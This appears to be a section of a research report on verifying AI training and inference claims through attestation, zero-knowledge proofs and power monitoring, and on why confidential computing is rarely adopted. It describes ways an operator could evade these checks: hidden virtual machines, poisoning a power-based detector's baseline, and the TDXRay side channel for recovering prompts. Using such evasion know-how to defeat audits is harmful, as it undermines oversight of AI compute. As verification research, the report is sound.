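In this design, the developer serves its model inside confidential virtual machines, with software that sends every prompt through safety filters. If a filter flags a conversation, another protected system decides how to respond. The software also records how much computing each request used and regularly adds a summary to a log that nobody can alter without detection. An auditor requests an attestation, as a customer's app does, and compares it with source code the auditor has reviewed. This lets the auditor confirm that the filters are in place without reading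 anyone's conversations.

Gloria Z argues that this plan is more realistic than one that requires new chips, because companies such as Apple and Meta already have commercial reasons to improve attestation and make their software easier to inspect. Regulators could build on that work. Auditors could also use the method to check that a government is not using AI for surveillance.

The main objection, which Gloria Z also raises, is that an attestation covers one virtual machine and not the whole computer. The operator can start a second virtual machine with a different model or no filters, and the first cannot detect it. Even a small share of a large data centre is enough to matter. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator diverts 1 per cent of their capacity:

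10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that rate, the hidden work reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. Gloria Z gives 10²⁴ as the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI researchers have proposed.

A proof for each answer could show that the answer had passed through the filters, but the developer could still use the model elsewhere without producing proofs. To support a claim about every use of the model, the developer would have to show that no readable copy of the weights exists outside the approved machines.

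Gloria Z suggests several ways to look for hidden work, including power meters, network records and re-running randomly chosen requests. An auditor could also have a GPU run a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. A GPU that had removed them from memory to make room for something else could not finish in time. But this test shows only what is in the GPU's memory, so an operator might keep the weights loaded and use spare processing time for other work.

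Another objection is that whoever controls Intel's, AMD's or NVIDIA's certification keys could forge attestations without stealing a key from any server. A bank may accept that risk, but a government would probably not accept evidence that depends on companies in a rival country. Gloria Z considers this one of the hardest problems and hopes that openly published chip designs will reduce it.

### "We trained this model in this way, with this much computing"

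Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model on a certain dataset, with certain settings and fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Training repeats one kind of step, sometimes millions of times. The model processes a batch of text, and a calculation called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. The optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, then produces new ones:

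θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, gₜ, ηₜ, sₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights before step t, and gₜ is the gradients, the results of backpropagation. The learning rate ηₜ sets how far the weights move, and sₜ holds the optimizer's own records. In the simplest case, a weight of 1.00 with a gradient of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 1.00 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96.

A proof of training has to show that each step followed this rule and started from the previous step's result, and that the first step started from weights the developer had already committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists the kinds of cheating such a proof must rule out, including swapping in unapproved data, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the settings.

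Proving every training step takes far too long for a large model. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that took 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with about 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. zkLLMPoT avoids this work by proving only how the finished model performs, although its full title calls it a proof of training.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed checking random parts of a training run instead:

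1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training step. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one step on them correctly.
2. During training, the GPUs calculate Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these roots in a chain of hashes. A device installed by the auditor separately hashes the traffic between the machines, which makes it harder to invent a run that never took place.
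3. The auditor signs the end of a stretch of the chain, so the developer can no longer change it. Only then does the auditor reveal which step and which values to check.
4. The developer reloads the weights stored for that step, runs the step again and proves in a zkVM that the chosen values are correct.

The zkVM would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so the developer would not have to train an integer version of the model.

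If 1 per cent of a table's entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries misses every wrong one with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If a table of 2,048 × 16,384 numbers has only one wrong entry, the same check finds it about once in 7,300 attempts. The auditor also has to pick a step in which the developer cheated. By the paper's estimates, proving one whole step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. The auditor can instead ask about a single table, which takes much less work.

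To support a claim about computing power, each proof would add the operations in its step to a running total and show that the total is still below the agreed limit.

#### What has been demonstrated

The estimated overhead for the developer is 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million training run. Most of it comes from making the GPUs round numbers the same way every time. This part is estimated at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. The total excludes producing the proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add a fraction of a per cent. It also assumes a particular way of dividing the work among GPUs. Another common method, which splits each layer's calculations, currently loses 64 to 89 per cent of its communication speed when results must be repeatable.

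Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is proving that backpropagation was run correctly for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which no one has done. The closest work they cite, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model, but it uses finite-field arithmetic and covers a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

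The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which are common in leading models. Hardware faults would also complicate audits. A run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B might contain between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, and the auditor would have to tell them apart from deliberate changes.

TEEs offer another way to check a training claim, because the chips could sign a certificate naming the code and data that produced a model. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described GPU protection as limited to one GPU at a time and so suited only to small checks. Asad and Grunseid have since run models on eight protected GPUs in one machine, but the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs in many machines.

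### Computers that nobody declared

Attestations and proofs help mainly with work that a developer declares. A developer could prove everything about one training run and carry out a forbidden one on other chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors would have to check declared work, look for undeclared work in known data centres, and look for hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these the inspectors checked least well.

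Electrical measurements could help find undeclared work in a known data centre. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a GPU's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on permitted activity, which was answering requests and sitting idle. The detector caught all 188 episodes of model training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

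The detector failed when its record of permitted activity included some training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second recordings. Adding 18 recordings of training raised the threshold enough that the detector missed all the training in one test, with no sign of a fault. An operator who secretly ran training while the inspectors made their reference recordings could disable the alarm this way. Kimpson used one GPU and a small model, and he did not test an operator who adjusts the hidden work to fool the detector.

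A single power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install but would give less detail. Training draws power in a regular rhythm as its steps repeat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) notes that the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, which may include that rhythm. Inspectors could also record all the data that enters or leaves the building. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), this would make it harder to get the results of secret work out, but would not directly prevent the work.

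None of these measurements can detect a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, and using intelligence agencies, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

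### When the suspect owns the hardware

In an international agreement, the state under inspection usually controls the data centre, so attestation alone is weak evidence. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand attacks by that state. Replacing 4 million flawed H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

One proposal is to check the work on separate computers that both sides can guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the chips in an inner room, so they would know that the tests ran properly. The inspected state would control the outer room and everything that left it, so it could release test results but keep the weights inside. The inspectors could use this cluster to test declared models and re-run random pieces of training. Nobody would have to trust an attestation, but the two sides would first have to agree on where to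 build the cluster and how to search the people who worked there.

The validity of a cryptographic proof does not depend on who owns the computer that produced it. But the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also requires the auditor to have a device that records network traffic, and somebody has to protect that device inside the inspected state's building.

### Writing the claim down exactly

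A valid proof can support a false conclusion if the statement it proves omits a relevant fact. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with reward models, which score other models' answers and often guide their training. Suppose a company pays workers according to such scores. A proof might show only that a model produced a score of 9, not whose answer it scored. A dishonest scorer could then attach the same proof to another worker's answer.

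The researchers took an ordinary proof of a model's output and changed six kinds of accompanying information that tie a score to a particular request and setup. The proof stayed valid every time. Their own system has the verifier check this information too, and it rejected every substitution they tried. Producing the evidence took 50 to 206 seconds for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The system doesn't prove that the provider correctly turned the original text into the numbers the model reads.

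Rules for AI developers are harder to state exactly than a payment for a score. Inspectors could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a set number of operations, but Baker and colleagues warn that such a limit may not achieve its purpose. More efficient algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so a developer could stay below the limit and still produce a model with the abilities the rule was meant to prevent.

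## If the tools are mature, why are they used so little?

Some of the tools are mature, and people use them every day in phones, payment cards and blockchains. In AI, proofs of a model's answers are rarely used because they are still experimental and take tens of times as much computing as the answers themselves. Attested hardware needs far less extra computing, and several companies sell it, but few customers have had a strong reason to ask for it, and checking it properly is hard.

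### How mature is each tool?

*Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), a report by the industry association the Confidential Computing Consortium, calls the technology a foundation on which companies are already building production AI. The more cautious *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, found that the technology makes many attacks harder but is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who targets a particular customer.

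The grades below depend on how long people have used each tool, who has checked it and how it has failed.

| Tool | In use since | Standards and outside checks | Record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM and measured boot | About 2003 | Industry standard | Few published values to compare measurements with | Mature chip, immature checking |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | A decade of academic study | Repeated attacks since 2017; stolen attestation keys in 2025 | Well understood, often broken |
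| Confidential virtual machines | 2021 for SEV-SNP, later for TDX | Standard for attested connections unfinished | Software and physical attacks | Usable on a trusted host |
| Confidential GPUs | 2023 | Firmware mostly closed | Forged CPU evidence defeats the GPU check | Early |
| SNARKs on blockchains | 2016 | Frequent audits, some machine-checked proofs | Many serious bugs, few known thefts | In daily use, still buggy |
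| Re-running with disputes | 2021 on Ethereum | No common standard for AI | Exact repeats are difficult with language models | Mature for exact programs, early for AI |
| Proofs of language models' answers | Prototypes only | Machine-checked proofs for FlashProve | Too new to have one | Experimental |

Certification is weakest for the function that remote customers most need certified, which is checking what a TEE is running. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, independent laboratories test security products against a published profile. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, has certified several TEEs this way, but none that offer this remote check, because no profile covered it as of October 2025.

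Some of the products are also very new. Microsoft made its current TDX machines generally available only in February 2026 (simranparkhe, 2026, *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*). Standards are still being written too. The framework for repeating attestation while a program runs, which includes MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), was still a draft for public comment in July.

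### How much people use them

The clearest figure for AI is Miller's November 2026 estimate that TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, or about 125 billion. Phala alone handled 40 to 75 billion a day in the month up to 11 November, but OpenRouter sent it nothing after that date.

But OpenRouter is only one gateway. It doesn't carry requests from iPhones to Apple's servers, from WhatsApp to Meta's, or from customers who buy directly from a provider. Attested hardware may therefore handle a much larger share of all AI use than of OpenRouter's traffic.

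The main figures for confidential computing in general come from Bues (2025), *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*, which reports a survey of 600 IT managers by the market research firm IDC. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sponsored the work.

| Stage | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| In production | 18.3% |
| Piloting or testing | 56.7% |
| Planning to deploy within two years | 18.7% |
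| No active plans | 6.3% |

Bues adds the first two rows and says 75 per cent of organisations are "already using" the technology. All the respondents help to specify or develop systems that process confidential or regulated data every week, so they are hardly typical. The survey also counted organisations rather than the amount of work they protect, so a bank with one protected server and a bank with a thousand would both have answered "in production".

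Even the 18 per cent may overstate how many organisations check attestation evidence. ANSSI advises customers to turn on confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence even if they never check an attestation, and some of the organisations in production may be using them that way. There seems to be no independent survey of similar size.

### Where people already rely on them

Ryan Hurst, a security specialist, writes on his blog Unmitigated Risk that smart cards, small computers in tamper-resistant packages, were doing cryptography for banks by the 1980s. Apple put a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, in the iPhone in 2013. Hurst says it succeeded because nobody had to set it up and because it protected things people cared about, their fingerprints and their money. The messaging service Signal uses SGX enclaves to find which of a user's contacts are on Signal without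 exposing the address book to its own servers.

In each case, one organisation designs the whole system and has its own reason to make the protection work. A bank, for instance, usually has to cover much of the fraud on its cards. Users don't have to do anything themselves. Apple's and Meta's AI services follow the same pattern, since the phone or the app checks the attestation for them. A business that calls a model from its own software has no such app, so its engineers have to add the check and keep it up to date.

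Blockchains are the heaviest users of both TEEs and proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks are built with trusted computing. At one block every 12 seconds, that is around 3,500 blocks a day. The main users of proofs are rollups, networks that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results there. Some rollups, such as Starknet, attach a SNARK to their results, while others, such as Arbitrum, allow time for the results to be challenged.

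Rollups probably pay for proofs mainly to protect users' money, rather than to save computing. At the costs Thaler estimated for Ethereum, a proof would have to replace nearly 40,000 re-runs to pay for itself. A false result could let a thief take other people's money within minutes. With a proof, the network can release funds without trusting the operator or waiting for someone to object. Proofs also suit rollups because one proof serves everyone who uses the network, and the rules for a valid transaction are exact.

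An AI answer usually has one reader, who may never find out that a cheaper model wrote it. Any loss may appear months later or not at all. Hardware developers have also focused on other customers. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for speeding up proofs and found that only three had been tested on a machine-learning model, each time an older kind of network than those behind chatbots.

### Cost, engineering and chip makers

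The extra computation is enough to explain why providers don't produce a cryptographic proof for every answer from a language model. It explains much less about the low use of attested hardware, which can run large models with a small slowdown if the operator tunes the software. Only 21.3 per cent of respondents in the IDC survey named slower computing as a challenge. The survey's sponsor would have welcomed a low figure, but speed tests on well-tuned systems also suggest that the slowdown is a minor obstacle. Checks based on a model's activations, such as TOPLOC, also require little extra computation, yet there is little sign that ordinary customers use them.

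Respondents named these problems far more often:

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Validating the chain of trust behind an attestation | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with little proof that it works | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Differences between cloud companies that tie a customer to one of them | 68.2% |
| Lack of standards | 62.2% |

ANSSI's findings support the first complaint. On the cloud services it examined, a customer could not attest every stage of a confidential virtual machine's startup. The cloud company supplies the first firmware to run and often doesn't let customers inspect or replace it. Software for releasing keys only after a successful attestation was also immature. Many customers also use their cloud company's database or key service, so they have to trust the company anyway and lose most of the benefit. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution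 Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the variety of hardware and proposes software that would hide the differences from developers.

Hurst emphasises a simpler gap, that hardly anyone publishes the values customers should compare measurements with. Millions of business computers have had TPMs since the mid-2000s, yet nobody built a way to distribute those values on a large scale. A standard format was close to complete by December 2025, but very few firmware and operating system vendors were publishing the values. The remaining work is tedious but not especially difficult, which suggests nobody has been willing to pay for it.

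The need to trust Intel, AMD and NVIDIA is a weaker explanation for low use among ordinary customers. A company that refuses attested hardware because it distrusts Intel will usually run the same work on an unattested Intel machine, where it still has to trust Intel, as well as the cloud company and the host software. The objection is much stronger for a government that wants to check work in a rival country.

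The difficulty of defining "correct" also affects some tools more than others. A customer who wants a proof must accept an integer version of the model, and one who wants to compare two runs must decide how large a rounding difference to allow. But a customer who only wants privacy does not need that definition, so this problem cannot explain why few people buy private inference.

### What customers and providers want

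Many customers seem content to rely on a contract rather than technical proof. According to an essay in the newsletter Last Week in AWS, confidential computing is "a marketing ploy" aimed at people who are paranoid about the cloud, and most companies probably wouldn't consider it. OpenRouter's customers could choose an attested provider and overwhelmingly did not. This is imperfect evidence, because attested providers offered mostly open models, and customers may have preferred other models or lower prices.

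Large businesses became more demanding in 2026, after public disputes over what data OpenAI and Anthropic had seen and kept. In September the Canadian company Cohere began offering inference in protected hardware that it says it cannot see into. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the software so that auditors can look for leaks.

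Anthropic responded with a system that stores the logs in cloud accounts the customer controls, which it announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The company says it worked with more than 100 customers on the design. According to 凤凰网, automated monitoring sends its warnings straight to the customer, who pays only for storage and network traffic. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) described the change as a softening of the company's earlier policy. The system gives customers control over stored prompts, but it doesn't give them evidence of what a server did with a prompt while answering it.

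Providers have a security reason to want logs. Anthropic says that some attackers steal business customers' login details, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. A provider that cannot read any traffic loses part of that defence. But the new systems from Anthropic and OpenAI both look for misuse automatically, without staff reading the content. OpenAI sells its version together with Private Inference, so it evidently thinks a provider can offer both. The need for logs may therefore become a weaker objection to using these tools.

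Attested services also lose some of the customers who care most about privacy. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs on company servers solve the privacy problem. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, they are less worried by AI that runs entirely on a phone. ANSSI tells anyone who fears their cloud company to find another one or use their own machines. The most likely buyers of attested AI are therefore people who trust a provider enough to use it but still want its claims verified.

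### What laws and public buyers reward

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, comes closest to a legal requirement. Its detailed rules call for encryption of data in use where necessary. If that isn't possible, a firm can process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A TEE is one way to comply, but a firm may choose another. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 77 per cent of respondents in the IDC survey said DORA made them more likely to consider confidential computing.

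French certification doesn't encourage the use of confidential computing. SecNumCloud, the state's scheme for trusted cloud services, has a section on protecting data from foreign laws, and ANSSI concluded that confidential computing is not enough to meet it. An American cloud company therefore can't satisfy that section just by encrypting customers' data in memory.

US government agencies can buy the technology more easily than before. Microsoft's *Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines* (2026) says that the company's SEV-SNP machines are now available at every level of government data classification, but this doesn't require agencies to use them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI developers, lists products from AMD, Intel, the large cloud companies and others, but it is only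 advice. It also repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the interposer attacks have disproved for current server chips.

### Weak incentives or the wrong tool?

One side of the dispute holds that the technology is good enough but nobody gains by moving first. Customers who can't detect cheating won't pay extra to prevent it, and providers don't lose business when nobody can check their work. Events in 2026 fit this account well. Once large customers complained, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI each announced a new privacy system in September, without needing to wait for a new generation of chips.

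Hurst objects that companies sell confidential computing as protection against threats its designers did not have in mind. Intel built SGX largely to protect films and other content on a desktop computer with one user. In a cloud, strangers share the processor, and the owner of the machine may be the attacker. AMD and Intel designed their confidential virtual machines for the cloud, but these virtual machines still share caches and other parts of the processor with the host.

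His most telling example is TDXRay, an attack that researchers from UC San Diego, Google and the German institute CISPA presented in 2026. Before a language model reads a prompt, its tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and different pieces make it read different places in memory. A malicious host operator can't decrypt that memory but can see which 64-byte lines the program accesses. The researchers used this to reconstruct prompts word for word from an encrypted TDX machine, without opening the server or breaking any cryptography.

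Hurst still supports the technology. He thinks it protects well against curious administrators and ordinary break-ins, but only partly against a skilled attacker who controls the host, and he complains that the marketing promises more.

Hurst is persuasive about what buyers should believe, but a poor fit does not by itself explain low use. He draws a comparison with login codes sent by text message, which companies still use widely although the US standards agency advised against them. He also says that the flaws are not stopping adoption now, because AI models are worth so much to their owners. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator could exploit TDX-based block building on Ethereum, yet ten months later nearly half of all Ethereum blocks still depended on trusted computing. To explain low use before the AI boom, Hurst lists difficult checking, poor developer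 tools and a lack of large markets alongside the attacks.

The incentives account is incomplete too, because it doesn't explain why so many organisations in the IDC survey were testing the technology but hadn't put it into production. They were interested enough to start, but something stopped them or slowed them down.

A gateway could test these explanations by offering the same model at the same price on an attested machine and an ordinary one, with software that checks the attestation automatically. If customers chose the attested machine, the burden of checking had probably been holding them back, and if they had no preference, the problem was low demand. Providers could also publish how many customers request an attestation. The incentives explanation would gain support if use rose on existing chips after a regulator made companies liable for leaked prompts. Hurst's case would gain support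 if use stayed low until chip makers closed the side channels and restored freshness protection to encrypted memory, and then rose among customers who distrust the host.

OpenRouter may provide an early test when it decides whether to restore zero data retention status to the endpoints that lost it. It could accept new contracts or ask for attestations, and its customers' traffic would show whether they cared which it chose.
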